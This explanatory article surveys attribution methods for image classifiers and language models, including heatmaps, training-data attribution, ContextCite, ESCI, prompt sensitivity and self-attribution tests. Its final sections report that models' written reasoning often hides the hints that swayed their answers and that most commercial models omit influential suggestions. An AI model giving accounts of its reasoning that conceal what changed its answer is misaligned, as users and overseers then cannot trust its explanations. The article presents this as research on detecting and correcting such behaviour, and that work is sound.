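Uninformative heatmaps can also confuse people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which participants learned to predict classifiers' decisions, including those of a biased husky and wolf classifier. During training, some participants saw explanations, some saw none, and some saw a map of what stood out visually in the image, which did not depend on the classifier. Participants who saw these maps did worse than those who saw no explanation.

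Visible flaws in an explanation can raise a false alarm, leading people to reject a correct prediction. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports a study in which a model showed participants its prediction and the concepts it had detected. In an exploratory analysis, when participants could not correct the concepts, each additional wrong concept multiplied their odds of following a correct prediction by 0.72. An 80% chance of following it would fall to about 74% after one wrong concept and 67% after two.

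Asking people whether they like an explanation doesn't test whether it reveals a spurious cue they didn't know about. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information and made them trust a classification. Their ratings measure how convincing the heatmaps were. If a model relies on a spurious cue, a convincing heatmap may be worse than an unconvincing one because it leads people to trust the model.

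### Cues that are absent from the inspected image

A heatmap can't highlight a hospital tag on a film that has none, even if the missing tag decided the prediction. Occlusion has no tag to cover, and integrated gradients with a blank corner as the baseline gives the corner's pixels an attribution of zero. Suppose a classifier adds 1 for visible signs of pneumonia and 2 for a tag, and diagnoses pneumonia if the total is at least 2. An untagged film from a sick patient scores 1, so the classifier misses the disease. The heatmap correctly highlights the lungs, which supplied the whole score, but it doesn't show the engineer that a tag would have raised the score enough for a diagnosis.

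Some methods can highlight the empty corner where the tag would be, since its absence is also evidence for the classifier. But they can do this only if the tag always appears in the same place, and a highlighted blank area is hard to interpret.

Summarising many heatmaps helps if at least some of the images contain the cue. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into meaningful regions, tabulates the attribution scores of each kind of region, and reports that these tables revealed spurious cues even when only a small fraction of images contained them. But the program that divides the images has to mark the cue as a region. When Adebayo and colleagues tried several such programs on their own images, the programs separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of examples and were ineffective for stripes and blur.

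Another approach is to look for the cue in the training images. In October 2025, Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, introduced a method that attributes a prediction to parts of particular training images. It first measures how strongly each training image influences the inspected one:

influence = (g_test · g_train) / (|g_test| · |g_train|)

Here g_test and g_train are lists of slopes showing how the loss on each image changes with the network's weights. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between them. For a network with only two weights and the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the influence would be 24/25 = 0.96. A small training step on the training image would also reduce the loss on the inspected image if the influence is positive, and would increase it if the influence is negative.

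The method then computes a second gradient, the slope of the influence with respect to each pixel of the training image. Plotting these slopes over the image gives a heatmap that shows where the influence is most sensitive to pixel changes. Bacha and George average the heatmap over about 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does.

To test the method on a cue absent from the test images, they trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of training photographs of sheep. The test photographs had no square, and the network often mistook the sheep in them for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which gave no hint of the cause. The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the new heatmaps highlighted the square.

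Bacha and George also tested the method numerically on small photographs. They kept only the 10% of a training image's pixels that the method scored highest, replaced the others with the average colour and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the inspected image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The advantage remained statistically significant until they kept 70% of the pixels. The heatmaps therefore contain information about which parts of a training image affect a prediction.

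There is much less evidence for absent cues. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of training images of dogs that had a coloured patch, from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, more of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the patch. But they were explaining predictions for images of ships that had the same patch, so an ordinary heatmap might have revealed it too. The main demonstration with an absent cue is the sheep experiment, where the researchers already knew the cue because they had planted it.

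In the hospital tag example, the engineer could start with an untagged film from a patient with pneumonia whom the classifier called healthy. If the method works as it did for the sheep, it would lead her to tagged pneumonia films, with the tags highlighted. She would need the network's weights and the training films, which a company that rents out its classifier may not provide. She would also need to find that misdiagnosed film. If she has many like it, she could already see from the classifier's error rate on them that something is wrong, and the training films could help her find the cause.

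## The two questions asked of language models

A classifier returns a score for each class, so it is clear which number an attribution has to explain. A language model returns text, which it generates one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Suppose a doctor gives a language model a patient's notes and two medical articles and asks which antibiotic to prescribe. The number to explain could be the probability of the antibiotic's name, or that of the whole reply:

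P(reply) = P(first token | prompt) × P(second token | prompt and first token) × …

A reply of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only 0.12, because the token probabilities are multiplied. Researchers therefore usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

The input parts can be tokens, sentences or whole documents. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the sentences of that reasoning can receive scores too. The choice of which parts to score matters because the model uses the text it has already written as input when it predicts the next token. If the reply mentions a dose twice, the model can copy the second mention from the first, and the article that supplied the dose may then score close to zero for the second mention.

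Unlike an ordinary citation, which should point to supporting text, an attribution should point to the text that caused the reply. If the model misreads a sentence in an article and recommends the wrong dose, the attribution should point to that sentence, even though nothing in the article supports the reply.

### Attention weights

Transformers seem to have attribution built in. The attention weights in each head add up to 1 and determine how much information comes from each preceding token. The model already computes these weights, so reading them takes almost no extra work.

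*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute over treating attention weights as explanations. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the value of attention as an explanation depends on how one defines and tests an explanation.

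There are good reasons to expect a mismatch. An attention head multiplies each token's weight by a content vector, so a token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes less (0.06) than one with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 (0.4). Pramanik and colleagues add that attention weights don't account for the other layers through which a token can affect the output. Even so, average attention did well in two of the faithfulness tests described earlier.

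Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, argue that the problem lies in averaging over heads that do different jobs. They gave a model a report on an American football match and asked for a kicker's shortest field goal. One head put high weights on 27, 21 and 25, the three distances in the model's answer, while two others put high weights on seemingly unrelated text. Their method, AT2, therefore gives each head its own coefficient:

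score of a source = Σ θ_h · a_h

Here a_h is the attention from head h to the source, averaged over the tokens of the reply. To find the coefficients θ_h, the researchers remove random parts of many training prompts, record how the probability of the reply changes, and fit the coefficients to predict those changes. AT2 can then score a new reply without removing anything. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it matches methods that remove parts of every new prompt, with a fraction of the computation, even for models where average attention is quite inaccurate. In effect, the researchers settle the dispute by experiment for each model, using removal as the standard.

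The gradient and relevance methods adapted to transformers also apply here, once the user chooses which token or reply to explain. They need a separate backward pass for each choice, and they have the same problems with baselines and conservation described earlier.

### Removing sentences from the prompt

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea behind LIME to the documents in a prompt. It splits the documents into sentences, deletes a random selection of them and computes the probability p of the original reply. After repeating this for many random selections, it converts each probability to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences remain. Each sentence's score is its weight in the linear model.

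For example, the language model might give a reply a probability of 0.88 with both medical articles, 0.5 with either one alone and 0.12 with neither. The logits are then about 2, 0 and −2, so each article has a weight of 2 and the linear model fits perfectly.

The fit also penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because a reply usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs. Running the deletions on a smaller model takes even less compute, but *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that smaller models give less faithful scores.

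Random deletion also helps when two articles overlap, like the two identical tags, because some runs leave out both. The linear model can then give weight to both, but it can't represent that either one alone is enough, so its predictions are less accurate.

The program can check for this by predicting the effects of new random deletions and correlating the predictions with the actual effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this correlation as one of their two tests. The other test measures how far the log-probability of the reply falls when the program deletes the top-scoring sentences. If the probability falls from 0.12 to 0.012, the log-probability falls by ln 10, or about 2.3.

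Deleting a sentence usually leaves readable text, which makes the missingness bias less of a worry than with blacked-out image patches. Deleting single tokens is more disruptive. Shilpika and colleagues instead average over every token that could stand in the gap, weighted by how probable the language model considers it given the rest of the prompt. Their score is

score of a token = ln [ P(reply | full prompt) / P(reply | prompt with that token unknown) ]

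This is conditional sampling using the language model's distribution. As usual with this method, a token that is easy to predict from the rest of the prompt scores close to zero, even if the model relies on it.

### Scoring sentences for a closed model

ContextCite needs the probability of a given reply, which companies that sell access to a model may not provide. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) developed ESCI, a method that trains two small networks and needs only prompts and replies.

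The first is a surrogate that learns which prompts and replies go together. It gives each pair a number E, called the energy, which should be low for real pairs and high for mismatched ones. Training minimises

loss = −ln [ h(real pair) / ( h(real pair) + Σ h(mismatched pair) ) ], with h = exp(−E/τ)

where τ is a constant. With τ = 1, an energy of −2 for the real pair and 0 for two mismatched ones, the loss is −ln(7.39/9.39), or 0.24. Some of the mismatched pairs use replies from people or other models, which teaches the surrogate the target model's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of an unrelated reply, which teaches it which content belongs together.

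The researchers tested whether the surrogate could distinguish the sentence a reply depended on from a distractor on the same topic. It was right 57.2% of the time when trained on style alone, barely better than guessing. It was right 84.2% of the time when trained on content alone and 95.4% when trained on both. Another language model wrote the test cases, so they may be easier to judge than real prompts.

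The second network, the interpreter, receives a prompt, a reply and one target sentence from the reply, and gives each prompt sentence a weight between 0 and 1. Its training minimises

E(selected sentences, target) − E(remaining sentences, target) + λ · (sum of the weights)

The selected sentences should fit the target well, the remaining ones should fit it badly, and the selection should be small.

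Rezaee and colleagues tested the selections by having language models write short biographies from lists of facts. They then reran each model twice, once with only the selected facts and once with only the rest, and a third network judged whether the new text implied the target sentence. For Llama-3.1-8B, ESCI scored 0.620 with the selected facts and 0.512 without them. The table compares this gap of 0.108 with those of other methods.

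| How the facts were selected | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |
| Matching words in the facts and the target | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Asking the model that wrote the biography | 0.066 | 0.289 |

Rezaee and colleagues conclude that ESCI beats self-explanation, in which the model itself reports which facts it used. On this measure that holds for Llama but not for Gemma, whose self-explanation had the largest gap in the table. On a second measure, the probability of the original sentence, word matching scored 0.725 for both models, while ESCI scored 0.124 and 0.204. When a model largely copies facts from a list, word matching works well, and a trained surrogate seems to add little.

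The gaps also depend on how many facts a method selects, a form of the retained-information problem. If a method selects very few, removing them leaves nearly the whole list intact, which probably explains why random selection scored well below zero. The 0.512 after removal is high partly because models can fill in facts from memory, and perhaps also because the judge had to choose between "implied" and "contradicted", with no option for text that doesn't address the point.

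ESCI's clearest advantage is that it needs fewer runs of the target model when there are more than 20 prompts to explain. The adapted LIME needed 1,000 runs per prompt, while ESCI needed 20,000 for training and none afterwards. But ESCI learns general patterns of which sentences go together, and these may differ from what the model used to produce an unusual reply. In one case, a user wrote "fuel octane." and then asked what would happen to a car. ESCI assigned the first phrase 0.88 of the weight, while two large language models assigned it none. Deleting the phrase and asking again would be a better guide to its influence than any of these three estimates.

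### Tracing tokens through internal features

All these methods connect the prompt directly to the reply. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that also shows intermediate steps. They replaced part of the model with a trained substitute that expresses the model's internal calculations through sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For one prompt, they computed how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph that runs from the prompt's tokens to the next token.

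In their best-known example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activates features related to Texas, which together with features for "capital" lead to "Austin". A heatmap could show that "Dallas" mattered but not that its effect went through the Texas features. The researchers tested this step by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

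The graphs have large gaps. The replacement model reproduces the original calculation imperfectly, and the method does not explain the attention weights. The researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A graph is therefore best read as a hypothesis about one prompt, which an intervention like the one with California can test.

### Details and prompts that should not matter

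A doctor who knows which sentences affected a model's reply still has to judge whether those sentences should have affected it. For some problems, mathematics can show whether a detail should matter. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) presents 155 physics problems, each in four versions that differ in one detail. A computer algebra program checked that this detail cannot affect the answer to any of the problems.

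In one problem, a model must calculate the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and the text also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². But its log-probability for that answer was 1.03 lower at 80 m² than at 10 m², a 2.8-fold drop in probability.

Mishra and colleagues counted a model as sensitive to a problem if the log-probability fell by at least 0.5 from the first version of the problem to any other. Qwen was sensitive to 50.0% of 140 problems and Llama-3.1-8B to 22.9%, but only 25 problems were in both groups. The cue's effect therefore depends on both the model and the problem, much as the hospital tag might affect predictions only on ambiguous films.

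The largest effects came from distractors close to the right answer. For example, the log-probability fell by 10 when a torque of 6.9 N·m appeared beside the correct answer of 6.928. Part of that drop may be harmless, since 6.9 is also the correct answer rounded to one decimal place. The test measures a model's confidence in one exact answer, which can fall without the model making more mistakes.

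Instructions can also affect a model in ways their content doesn't explain. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for unrelated instructions that improve a model's performance on a task. A language model wrote 24 prompts about topics such as tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that used words related to the task. The researchers tested the rest on questions with known answers, had the language model rewrite the best five into 24 new ones, and repeated this for three rounds.

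The table shows accuracy averaged over seven sets of questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects. The general prompts include well-known instructions, such as asking the model to think step by step. PromptWizard is a program that optimises a prompt for a particular task.

| Model | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
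| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

An unrelated prompt can match or beat one written for the task. This doesn't mean that unrelated text generally helps, because each of these prompts was chosen as the best of many candidates on labelled examples. The prompts also transferred poorly between tasks. OLMo solved 89.7% of a set of school mathematics problems with a prompt chosen using those problems, but 14.2% with one chosen using medical questions.

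Some of the advantage may come from the format of the answers. With the general prompts, the largest model solved only 47 to 83% of the school problems, which seems low for its size and could mean that the scoring program missed correct answers. The unrelated prompts still included an instruction to answer the question directly. In a test on difficult science questions, Batorski and colleagues replaced nearly all of the prompt's wording with gibberish, keeping only the format instructions. The largest model scored 55.2% with this prompt and 54.4% with a readable unrelated one, so the subject of the prompt evidently contributed little there.

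Other prompts steered models towards a particular answer. One made the largest model choose option A on 99.7% of the science questions, compared with 92.2% for a direct order to do so. That prompt was more relevant than it sounds, because the researchers had asked for themes of primacy. With gibberish, the figure was only 56.7%.

### Hints and stated reasoning

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can describe how it reached its answer. Researchers test these descriptions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's answer follows the hint and whether its reasoning mentions it.

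In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether language models mention the hints that influence their answers. In one version, they suggested a wrong answer in the prompt. In another, they arranged the example questions so that the right answer was always option A. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' written reasoning justified the wrong answers while almost never mentioning the hint. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic repeated the test with models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

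Later work separates the reasoning from the final answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 papers by Young, which found that reasoning models acknowledge misleading hints more often in their reasoning than in their answers. Users often see only the answer, so a doctor who suggests "pneumonia" and gets "pneumonia" back may mistake a repetition of the suggestion for a second opinion.

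### Testing self-attribution

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested models for self-attribution, which they define as naming outside information in an answer when, and only when, it changed that answer. Each question came with information that pointed to a particular answer, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". The model had to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or stating that there was none.

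To measure influence, the researchers removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once in the four attempts without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave a different answer when the suggestion was present, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. They dropped the remaining cases, in which the model gave the suggested answer exactly twice without the suggestion.

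A model makes an omission error when it fails to credit an influential suggestion, and a false attribution when it credits a non-influential one. Balanced accuracy combines the two:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) / 2

A model that omits 10 of 40 influential suggestions and wrongly credits 16 of 160 that had no influence has error rates of 25% and 10%, and a balanced accuracy of 0.825. A model that always or never credits the suggestion scores 0.5.

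The labels are least reliable when the model is unsure. If the model would give the suggested answer half the time without the suggestion, a label based on four attempts would be "influential" 31% of the time, "non-influential" 31% of the time and unusable otherwise. Zhou and colleagues found that both kinds of error were more common on questions where the model's knowledge was uncertain.

The next table gives results for some of the study's eleven leading commercial models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. The last two rows show a small open model before and after the training described below.

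| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Most of the commercial models omitted nearly all the suggestions that had influenced them. But wrong suggestions influenced the models in at most 5.9% of cases on trivia and 11.8% on misconceptions, so each model's omission rate is based on 126 to 396 such cases.

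### Training with counterfactual answers

Zhou and colleagues also developed CREDIT, a training method that changes only the last line of a model's own replies. If the four extra attempts show that the suggestion was influential, the new line names it and states that the answer would have been different without it. Otherwise, the line states that the answer relied on nothing supplied. The model then trains on the corrected replies. The data needs no hand labeling because the labels come from the answers the model gives when the information is removed.

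On a smaller test of 105 trivia questions, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. The omission rate fell from 100% to 14%, while the false-attribution rate rose from 1% to 14%. Training with shuffled labels left balanced accuracy at 0.50, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format.

The researchers also trained the same model to admit the influence in its reasoning instead. It reached 0.74 in its reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in its final answer. A developer who monitors the reasoning could therefore learn about the influence without the user finding out.

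The figure of 0.86 is less impressive than it looks because a simple rule scores between 0.76 and 0.89 without examining the model. The rule attributes an answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree, and it works mainly because a model seldom gives the suggested wrong answer without the suggestion. In the harder cases, where the answer agrees with the suggestion, the rule scores 0.5. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy in these cases rose from 0.49 to 0.77, and from 0.52 to 0.74 on the larger set of questions. This is good evidence that the model learned something about whether an answer depends on the suggestion as well as whether the two agree, though it still makes many mistakes.

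The skill carried over only partly to other kinds of information. CREDIT trained the model on user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI system. Among kinds not used in training, balanced accuracy improved for tags in the question's metadata (0.51 to 0.75) and claims of expertise (0.68 to 0.79), but hardly changed for notes in the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions to the model (0.62 to 0.63). Training the model only on user suggestions made it worse at crediting search results (0.72 to 0.53), apparently because it had learned to credit either a suggestion or nothing.

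Even an accurate last line doesn't show whether the model should have used the information. A user's guess at a trivia answer is a poor reason to change an answer, but a search result may be a very good one. Qwen3-8B was also about as easy to mislead after training as before. On a set of 500 questions, wrong suggestions turned 19% of its correct answers into wrong ones before training and 18% afterwards.

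"Non-influential" here also means only that a suggestion didn't change the model's answer. A suggestion can make a model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway, and the test would not detect this. The floor area, for example, changed Qwen's confidence but not its answer. For important decisions, Zhou and colleagues recommend checking the model's statements by running it again without each piece of information. The doctor would ask the question again without mentioning pneumonia.
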